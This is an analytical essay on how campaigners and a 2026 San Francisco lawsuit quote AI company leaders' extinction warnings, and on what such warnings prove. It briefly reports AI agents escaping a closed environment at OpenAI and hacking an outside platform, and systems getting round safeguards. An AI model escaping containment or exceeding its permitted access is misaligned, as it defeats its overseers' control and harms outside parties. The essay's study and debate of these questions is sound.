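# Quoting AI company leaders' extinction warnings as evidence of AI risk

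## What AI company leaders have said, and how campaigners quote it

Campaigners who want governments to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) often support their case by quoting the people who build it. They mainly quote the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Each has publicly warned that AI could go disastrously wrong and has signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work.

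The campaigners reason that the danger must be serious if even the people building AI are afraid of it. Critics answer that such warnings exaggerate the technology and benefit the companies whose leaders give them. Some accuse the campaigners of criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts and spreads companies' exaggerated claims about how powerful their technology is. The dispute mixes up three questions: whether the leaders mean what they say, whether their warnings are evidence that the risk is real, and whether quoting them changes anyone's mind. Answering any of these well requires an accurate record of what the leaders said.

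### The San Francisco lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on that date, and to stop AI systems from running research into stronger AI on their own (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

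The suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents escaped a closed environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. It then quotes Altman's remarks from 2015 and 2016 and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also quotes Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a milder passage in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta mentions the need to keep control of superintelligence.

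The plaintiffs use these words to show that the danger is real and that the companies know about it. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," they write, adding that science and independent experts support the companies' warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) leads with the allegation that the companies knowingly created a technology with catastrophic risks. Knowledge is much easier to prove from a quotation than the danger itself, because a chief executive who has described a danger in public can hardly deny having heard of it, but the description could still be wrong.

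These are all allegations. According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately reply. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI Unit* (2026) noted that a day after the suit, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. No ruling has surfaced in the weeks since. Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of AI systems getting round their safeguards is credible, but he considers the claims about existential threats speculative and thinks the injunction would be hard to win.

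### The 2023 extinction statement

One sentence is the most convenient to quote because it is short and all three leaders signed it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The Center for AI Safety gives two purposes for its *Statement on AI Risk* on the page that hosts it. People found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the Center hoped a very short text would make that easier. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures shared the concern.

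The list of names served that second purpose. Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, it includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories include Bill Gates, professors from Chinese universities, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes the absence of Meta's leaders. It also says the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so there is no doubt that the three chief executives agreed to the words.

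They agreed to rather little. The sentence gives no date and no probability, so someone who puts extinction risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign without contradicting each other. It contains no account of how AI would kill everyone, whether through a system that escapes control or through a person who uses one to make a weapon. It also contains no policy, so a signatory may want a ban, a licence system, more research money, or more attention from governments. A campaigner can fairly cite it to show that these people do not regard extinction from AI as a fantasy, but not to show that they think extinction likely or support a halt to development.

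The organisers overstated the statement on the day it was published. In the headline of their press release, they said top scientists were warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That compares the sizes of the risks, while the signatories had compared only their priority. A person can think that two dangers both deserve a global effort without thinking they are equally large.

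### The record from 2015 to 2026

Anything more specific has to come from the leaders' individual statements. ControlAI, a campaign group that also briefs lawmakers, keeps a public page of dated quotations from people in and around the industry. The table below draws mainly on that page, adds several items it lacks, and gives the original occasion where known. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that appears in the table, means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all mental tasks.

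| Date | Speaker and occasion | Substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2015 | Altman, in the blog post *Machine Intelligence, Part 1* | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| June 2015 | Altman, on stage at a conference run by Airbnb | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| October 2016 | Altman, in a *New Yorker* profile | Prepares for survival, with an AI attack among the scenarios |
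| July 2017 | Amodei | Sees no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity |
| January 2023 | Altman, in an interview with StrictlyVC | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| February 2023 | Altman, in OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | A superintelligence with the wrong aims "could cause grievous harm to the world" |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Sign the 2023 extinction statement |
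| July 2023 | Amodei | In two or three years a trick that defeats a model's safeguards "could be life or death" |
| October 2023 | Amodei, on Logan Bartlett's podcast | Puts the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25% |
| October 2023 | Hassabis, in the *Guardian* | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change |
| November 2023 | Altman | Does not think that humans will all go extinct |
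| February 2025 | Hassabis | Finds it "insane" to say there is nothing to worry about |
| June 2025 | Altman, in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* | "The takeoff has started", though so far it is "much less weird" than one might expect |
| September 2025 | Amodei, at an Axios event | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| October 2025 | Altman | Answers "Yes" when asked if superintelligence is still the greatest threat to mankind's existence |
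| January 2026 | Amodei, in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, in an amended share registration | Insurers as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident |

Altman's first two entries date from when he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. The February post is more careful than the line people quote from it. Altman wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human, whereas superhuman AI could. So "greatest" ranks AI by how bad the worst case is rather than by how likely it is.

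The same distinction explains two later remarks by Altman that seem to conflict. In November 2023 he said that he did not think we would all go extinct, and in October 2025 he still called superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence. A person can hold both views, just as someone can call nuclear war the greatest danger of the age without expecting to die in one. Anyone who quotes only the second remark gives listeners the impression that Altman expects extinction, which he has denied.

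Of the three, only Amodei has numbers in the table. His warnings have also become more urgent, from a possibility "in principle" in 2017 to "real danger" in 2026. In the latest entry, his company told prospective investors about the insurance problem two days before the nonprofits sued. Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that some heads of large AI companies had by then also spoken in favour of slowing development so that safety measures could catch up.

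Apart from his signature on the 2023 extinction statement, Hassabis's entries contain neither the word "extinction" nor any probability. He compares AI with climate change, which he complains the world took too long to respond to, and rejects complacency. Campaigners who write that "the heads of the top AI companies" expect a one-in-four chance of disaster are therefore attributing one man's estimate to two others who gave none.

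### Collections, leaflets and talking-point sheets

The quotations reach the public in several formats, some of which provide more context than others. ControlAI's page is among those that provide more. It groups speakers into categories such as industry leaders, researchers and policy figures, and gives each quotation a month and a link to a source so that readers can check it. It has eight entries for Altman, five for Amodei and three for Hassabis.

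However, the page prints the 2023 extinction statement in quotation marks under Altman's name and again under Hassabis's, as if each man had written it, when they had signed a text that somebody else published. It omits the statement under Amodei, who also signed. The selection also leans toward warnings. It leaves out Altman's remark of November 2023 and quotes Amodei's 25% without the 75% chance of a good outcome that he gave with it. But it does include a passage in which Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, calls himself optimistic while rating the underlying risk as high.

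PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes the leaders on leaflets, where a quotation has to be short and make its point to a passer-by within seconds. Campaigners also prepare talking points for volunteers to use in meetings with legislators, and these may shorten a quotation further, to a job title and a percentage. Dates and qualifications are usually cut first, and Amodei's estimate loses most of its meaning without its qualification.

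### Amodei's 25%

In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. People often misquote this as a 25% chance of human extinction. Swenson reported it accurately, as a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes very badly and a 3 in 4 chance that it goes well.

Amodei's 25% figure covers every way things could go very badly, and extinction is only one of them. The chance of extinction is therefore 25% multiplied by the share of those outcomes in which everyone dies. That comes to 12.5% if the share is one half and 2.5% if it is one tenth. Amodei did not give the share, so his figure implies only that his estimate of extinction risk is no higher than 25%.

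Amodei's earlier estimate suggests how wide the category is. In October 2023, he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and said he was adding several dangers together: a model going wrong by itself, people or states misusing one, AI setting off conflict between them, and society failing to cope. Many such disasters would leave most people alive. The two estimates also don't show that Amodei grew more worried between 2023 and 2025, because their wording differs and 25% was already the top of his earlier range.

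The San Francisco plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., handle Amodei's 25% estimate mostly well. They quote the phrase "really, really badly" and attach the number to it. But in the next sentence they write that this threat, according to Amodei, includes a large-scale biological attack, citing a July 2023 news report that is more than two years older than the estimate. Amodei did warn of biological attacks, but the plaintiffs have joined two separate statements so that the older one appears to explain the newer.

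Elsewhere they write more loosely that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, "including the deaths of literally every human being on the planet". Strictly, the odds cover all extreme devastation, of which human extinction is only one form, but most readers will think the companies have published high odds of extinction.

### Altman's 2015 quip

The most popular quotation is at least partly a joke. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* reported an on-stage interview in which Mike Curtis, a vice-president at Airbnb, asked Altman about topics ranging from a start-up bubble to nuclear power. On the market for AI, Altman replied that it would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", then added, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

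Later sources word Altman's remark differently. ControlAI gives a longer ending, about companies "created with serious machine learning". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world*, which complains that the line has gone viral without its context, has Altman say that AI will "probably, most likely, sort of" bring the world to an end. ControlAI's version omits "sort of", which matters because someone making a forecast would not talk that way. ControlAI also dates the remark to July 2015, which cannot be right, because Galef (2015) discussed it on 6 June in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*.

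In the lawsuit, the plaintiffs write that Altman "announced" that AI would probably end the world, close the quotation there, and present the part about great companies as a separate statement, so the remark no longer reads as a joke. They cite an article that a Stanford institute published in 2024, nine years after the event. A judge reading the passage could not tell that Altman was entertaining a conference audience.

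Still, it would be wrong to dismiss the line as a mere joke. According to Galef, Altman said in the same interview that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such work. Only a few months earlier, he had published his blog post on the greatest threat to humanity. Shin (2023), in *Fortune*, struck about the right balance by calling the line "at least partially in jest" and then listing worries that Altman had expressed in earnest. Campaigners who want to show that Altman was worried in 2015 don't need the quip, because they can quote the blog post, which he worded deliberately and meant literally.

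The plaintiffs' third quotation from Altman has a similar problem. They write that he preps for survival because of the risk that AI attacks us. In their source, a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, Altman named three scenarios that his friends liked to discuss, starting with the release of a lethal synthetic virus, followed by an attack by AI and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources. The plaintiffs left out the virus and the nuclear war, which didn't suit their case.

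### The claim that estimates start at 10%

One talking-point sheet for meetings with legislators includes the claim that experts' estimates of the risk start at 10%. ControlAI's own page has a lower estimate from an expert, which is enough to refute this. Shane Legg, when asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI, answered: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." On the same page, Stuart Russell says the companies believe there is "maybe a 5 or 10% chance" of losing control and facing extinction, though he is reporting their view and not his own. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put money into AI safety, claimed in 2023 only that he had met nobody in the AI laboratories who put the risk below 1%.

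Even 5% is not a true minimum, because campaigners compiled the page to show how worried prominent people are, and an expert who thinks the danger negligible is unlikely to appear on it. A volunteer citing such a collection could honestly tell a legislator only that some leading figures have given estimates from about 5% to more than 50%, with the higher figure from Hinton, and that they were not all estimating the same event.

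## What a warning from an interested party can prove

Most people cannot judge whether a future AI system might kill everyone, so they look to those who seem able to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI's dangers, lists risk estimates from prominent figures, including Amodei. It argues that the dangers deserve serious attention because knowledgeable people believe in them, "including those who developed the AI systems creating these risks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly cites the 2023 extinction statement, Bengio and a survey of researchers, then quotes Amodei, Altman and Musk to show that the people running the companies share the worry.

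The inference assumes that the leaders know the technology and that warning about it is against their interests, because a company does not normally gain by telling customers and governments that its product could be lethal. People who know a subject and speak against their own interests are usually credible.

The premise about knowledge is only partly true. The three chief executives see their companies' systems before the public does, and Amodei and Hassabis were researchers before they were executives, so they are good witnesses on what present systems can do. But extinction depends on machines nobody has built yet and on how governments and rival companies respond, and no one has a record of forecasting such things well. Critics have mostly attacked the premise about cost instead.

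### Costly statements and courtroom admissions

People sometimes call the leaders' warnings "admissions", which blurs a legal distinction. A statement against interest is credible because making it harms the speaker's interests. A legal admission is something an opponent in court can use against the speaker, whether or not saying it harmed those interests.

California's rules of evidence, which apply in the San Francisco lawsuit, cover both. Section 1230 (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 1230*) concerns speakers who cannot testify. A court may consider such a person's earlier statement if the person knew enough about the subject and the statement was so damaging when made that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it. The damage can be to money or property, or it can be a risk of legal liability or of "hatred, ridicule, or social disgrace". The California Law Revision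 Commission's staff memo *Comparison of Evidence Code with Federal Rules* (2003) quotes a legal scholar's explanation that people do not usually say untrue things that they expect to hurt them. The campaigners' reasoning is almost the same, since it also relies on the speaker's knowledge and the harm the speaker risks by making the statement.

California's rule on admissions, section 1220 of its Evidence Code (Justia, *CA Ev Code § 1220*, 2024), lets one side in a lawsuit use the other side's own statements against it. According to a practice guide, vLex's *Chapter 3*, the statement does not have to admit anything or be against the speaker's interest, so a boast qualifies as well as a confession. The scholar quoted by the California Law Revision Commission explains that the rule exists because the party will be at the trial and can correct or explain its own words, a reason that has little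 to do with whether those words were honest.

The plaintiffs in San Francisco cannot easily use section 1230, because Altman and Amodei are available to testify. They would more likely rely on section 1222, which covers statements by people whom a party has authorised to speak for it on a subject (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 1222*). A chief executive's statements would normally qualify, but only against his own company. The plaintiffs could therefore use Amodei's 25% against Anthropic but not, under this rule, against Google or Meta. Altman's warnings of February and June 2015 fit this rule badly, because OpenAI did not exist until that December and could not have authorised them. The plaintiffs might still use them to show what Altman knew, because the hearsay rule restricts earlier statements only when someone offers them to prove that their content is true.

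A judge could thus admit many of the quotations without finding any of them credible. But under section 1230, both credibility and motive would matter. In People v. Geier (2007), the California Supreme Court held that judges may consider "the possible motivation of the declarant" when they decide whether a statement was truly against the speaker's interest, according to a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi.

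### How far a warning should move a listener

A small calculation shows why motive matters so much. The numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk or of any leader's honesty.

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance a leader would warn if the risk were serious and a 40% chance if it were not. In 1,000 equally likely worlds, the risk would be serious in 100. The leader would warn in 80 of those and in 360 of the other 900. The risk is serious in 80 of the 440 worlds with a warning, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to about 18%.

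If warnings bring in money or influence, the leader might warn with probability 0.8 whether or not the risk is serious. The leader then warns in 80 serious worlds and 720 others, and belief stays at 10%. If warning would instead harm the leader, the probability might fall to 0.04 when the risk is not serious and stay at 0.8 when it is. A warning would then raise belief to about 69%. Lawyers use similar reasoning when they trust a statement against interest.

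How much a warning should change belief in serious danger depends only on how likely leaders are to warn if the danger is serious, relative to how likely they are to warn if it is not. A warning they would have given either way is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so it leaves belief at 10%. Belief would fall below 10% only if leaders were more likely to warn when the danger was not serious.

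Real warnings are hard to place on this scale. Anthropic warned investors about catastrophic incidents that insurers may be unable to cover. This seems to go against the company's interests, but investors who lose money can sue a company that hid a known risk, so its lawyers have a reason to list every danger they can think of. The lawsuit has also made old warnings harmful to the people who gave them, who may not have expected this, and only harm they foresaw can be evidence of their honesty.

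### Criti-hype and the charge of marketing

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term criti-hype. VICE's podcast page *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* links the idea to his post "You're Doing it Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" and to fears of AI killing everyone.

In March 2023, before that year's extinction statement, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used the term in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They were criticising an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter cited OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Kapoor and Narayanan objected that tests designed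 for humans reveal little about how useful a model is in the real world. They argued that the letter, by repeating the company's claim, made AI look far more powerful than it was and so helped the companies it was meant to restrain.

The same complaint could apply to a campaigner who quotes Altman on superintelligence without asking whether anyone can build it. But it holds only if the claims about AI's abilities are exaggerated, and critics must show that anew for each generation of systems. Kapoor and Narayanan were judging GPT-4 in 2023, and anyone who repeats that criticism unchanged is relying on an outdated picture of what AI can do. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing a collection of manuscripts on AI's progress in mathematics, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points to accounts of mathematicians who fear for their profession.

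Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, more directly disputed the premise that such warnings go against the speaker's interests. Writing in Undark in 2023, he said he thought most signatories of the extinction statement were genuinely concerned, but that the warning also suited the industry. Talking about a hypothetical threat, he argued, takes far less sacrifice than fixing the bias, surveillance and job losses that AI already causes. He also called doomsaying "great marketing," because if AI is powerful enough to end humanity, any business that doesn't adopt it will worry about being left behind.

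In the illustration's terms, Calo is saying that leaders would probably warn even if the risk were not serious. Their sincerity does not solve this problem, because someone whose career depends on AI being enormously powerful may come to believe that it is, and may then warn in good faith whatever the facts are.

There is some evidence against the marketing theory. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in generative AI. They suggest a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the risks of their products, so AI leaders who warn are behaving unusually. Altman's February 2015 blog post is especially hard for the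 theory to explain, because he had no AI company to promote at the time.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) adds that it would be odd for a think tank or nonprofit looking for money to choose such a niche subject and study it for years. That is a reasonable defence of nonprofits, but not of companies that sell AI.

### The argument about power

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) worried more about who would write the rules than about sales. In their reply to the extinction statement, they argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. They said the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do that, and that the regulations those leaders had proposed "would further cement their power". Their concern was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the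 rules that govern them for their own benefit. For example, a company worth billions may easily afford a costly licence that a new competitor cannot.

Lazar and colleagues accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made it more likely that some future AI would wipe out humanity, but they thought other risks were as important and far more urgent. They also argued that signatories who really expected near-term AI to kill everyone should shut down their data centres, which is a challenge to the companies' conduct more than to their statements.

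Swoboda and colleagues reply that many signatories were academics, politicians and philanthropists who do not share the executives' interests. They add that technology executives have long dominated policy discussions because they already have power and resources, with or without talk of extinction. Neither point shows that the rules the leaders proposed were good. The power argument gives legislators a reason to distrust a company's proposed remedy, but a company can propose a self-serving remedy for a real danger. A campaigner can therefore quote Altman's warning without endorsing any law he supports.

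### The distraction argument

Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender make a different objection in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, and that companies distract regulators from these harms by talking about imaginary ones. They say the extinction statement treats AI's danger as akin to nuclear war, repeating the slip in the organisers' own press release.

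Bender still held this view in 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that she told the BBC that AI companies say "look over here" so that people ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In his version of the argument, Calo wrote that money and attention are finite, and that the extinction statement itself seemed to acknowledge this by using the word "priority".

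Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps and tested each. Its proponents claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI, and they infer that present harms therefore get less attention. The philosophers found these claims largely unsupported. In California, for instance, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conceded that some trade-offs exist, because work to remove bias from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so this reply also comes partly from an interested party.

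Researchers have also run experiments to test whether the warnings distract people. Whatever the results, a true warning can distract people just as well as a false one. Distraction bears on the leaders' credibility only if they warn in order to distract, because they would then have a reason to warn whether or not the danger was serious.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed a broader case that does not depend on anyone's motives. They have argued since April 2025 that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes them as saying that this is "not to understate its impact". They reject both utopian and dystopian predictions because both tend to treat AI like a separate species.

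Bender takes a different position. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she says that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and that companies use the word to ask investors for money. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will transform the economy over time and still think Bender far too dismissive. Campaigners who prove that AI is powerful answer Bender but do little to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology, because that claim does not depend on chief executives being insincere.

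### Whether motives matter at all

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think the dispute over motives is mostly irrelevant. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that chief executives may exploit talk of danger. But they write that such questions "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". A danger may be real whether or not it is profitable to discuss. They ask readers to judge the technical arguments instead.

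Campaigners can correctly reply that a bad motive does not refute a claim, but that reply also limits what they can do with the quotations. If the leaders' greed is no evidence that AI is safe, their fear cannot settle the question either, so campaigners have to be ready to explain why AI might be dangerous. Many listeners will not be able to follow that explanation, so the argument keeps returning to the credibility of witnesses.

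Soares and Yudkowsky also dispute that the leaders talk up the danger. They note that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but did not mention the threat to humanity's existence. Hanna and Bender think Altman did allude to extinction at a congressional hearing when he suggested that AI could go "quite wrong", but that phrase is so vague that it is poor evidence for either reading.

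### Scientists without a company stake

Soares and Yudkowsky do cite witnesses, chiefly people who have no AI company to promote. Their testimony is strongest when they reached their views independently. In the illustration, one leader's warning raised belief from 10% to about 18%. If a second leader only repeats the first one's judgement, belief should stay at about 18%. If the second leader judges independently, with the same probabilities as the first, 64 of the 80 serious worlds and 144 of the other 360 remain, so belief rises to about 31%.

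The three chief executives are not fully independent of one another. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. If Anyone Builds It records that Soares and Yudkowsky warned Altman and Musk before those two co-founded OpenAI, and advised Amodei before he joined it. At least some of the leaders therefore heard the case for danger from the same two people, so three signatures on one statement should count for less than three separate findings.

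*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is an extreme example of agreement without independence. Kauk asked 241 AI language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat what is in their training data, including published polls of experts. Their answers therefore shouldn't be treated as 241 independent estimates.

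Hinton and Bengio are much better witnesses. Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he left mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Bengio, a university professor, put the probability of catastrophe at 20% the same year. Their warnings cannot be advertisements for a company they run, though they have read the same arguments as everyone else.

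Yet the most eminent scientists disagree about the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Hinton at 10% to 20%, though he has also given a figure above 50%, and puts Yann LeCun below 0.01%. LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, so a campaigner who cites those two because they are distinguished should also mention him. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, however, and a company that sells AI can profit from reassurance as well as from alarm.

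Researchers at AI companies have also given estimates, some higher than any chief executive's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects three. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not slow down together. These estimates show that alarm inside the companies extends beyond the executives who raise money. They cannot be averaged because their deadlines and conditions differ.

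### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids the problem of choosing famous names. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in 2023, so it predates most of the systems now in use. On the same question that Kauk later put to the language models, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Half of the researchers said 5% or less, which is another reason to drop the talking point that expert estimates start at 10%.

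Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people might have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who led the survey, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. People who were already very worried about AI are therefore unlikely to have produced the result. It also means that many respondents gave quick impressions of a subject they had hardly considered, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates. She thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

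No newer survey with a comparable extinction question has replaced it. Grace ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025, and Kauk was still using the 2023 figures as a benchmark in November 2026. The closest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), questioned 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophic results by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. However, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A financial crisis that killed nobody could count, so the results are little evidence about extinction. It was also a Delphi study, in which experts usually see the group's answers between rounds and can revise their own, so their final answers are not fully independent either.

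## What the companies' conduct shows

Nobody can observe a chief executive's beliefs directly, but the public record shows who warned of extinction, when, and which laws their companies fought. Each of the three usual explanations for the warnings predicts a different pattern in that record.

| | If the fear is sincere | If it is marketing | If it is regulatory capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
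| Who warns | People who thought hard about the danger, whatever they sell | Companies whose value depends on AI being enormously powerful | Established companies that can afford costly rules |
| When | Before they have a product, and in private too | Around launches and fundraising | While legislators are writing rules |
| Which laws they support | Binding ones, even at some cost | None in particular | Ones that burden rivals more than themselves |
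| Their own development | Restraint, at least if rivals join in | No restraint | Restraint that mostly binds others |

The explanations for the warnings can overlap, since a founder who fears AI may still try to sell it. The companies' conduct can therefore count only against claims that a single explanation is the whole story, such as the claim that leaders warn of extinction solely to sell AI.

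### Who warns

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the idea that large technology companies had jointly promoted warnings that AI could cause human extinction, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* He reasoned that if these warnings benefited the companies, their chief executives should be spreading them. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence.

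The heads of the specialised AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all warned of extinction. Leaders of other technology companies mostly dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. When Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, said AI was no different from a microwave oven.

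The divide has since become less clear. Pichai of Google had already named loss of control as AI's downside in 2023, and in June 2025 he rated the underlying risk as high. ControlAI quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as writing in November 2025 that systems able to improve endlessly and adopt their own purposes "must be avoided at all costs". Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, so he may have had this worry before he joined Microsoft. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, named "omnicide" in March 2025 as the worst foreseeable outcome of a crash programme to build superintelligence, but he was still running Scale AI at the time.

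Huang's position has not changed. In 2025 he suggested that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei vehemently denied this. In 2026 Huang blamed public distrust of AI for an innovation gap that favours China, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*.

This pattern does not fit well with an industry-wide scheme, because the companies with the most money at stake mostly said the opposite of what such a scheme would have required. Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

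However, the comparison does not rule out a marketing motive at particular companies. Microsoft could prosper from ordinary software if AI disappointed, but investors in OpenAI and Anthropic were paying for the possibility that AI would transform everything, and a warning of extinction implies that it might. Sincere fear would also explain this pattern, because several founders of the specialised companies worried about AI before they started building it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also specialises in AI, slightly weakens the marketing theory. It had much the same product to promote, though under a very different government, yet the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded that the company and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks at all.

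### When they warned

Altman and Musk were warning publicly about AI by early 2015, before OpenAI existed. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that the warnings were a "corporate PR stunt", because the concerns "go back decades". He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly desperate for someone to defuse the race (transcript on openparliament.ca).

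Krueger is right that AI companies did not originate the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but they may still profit from repeating it now.

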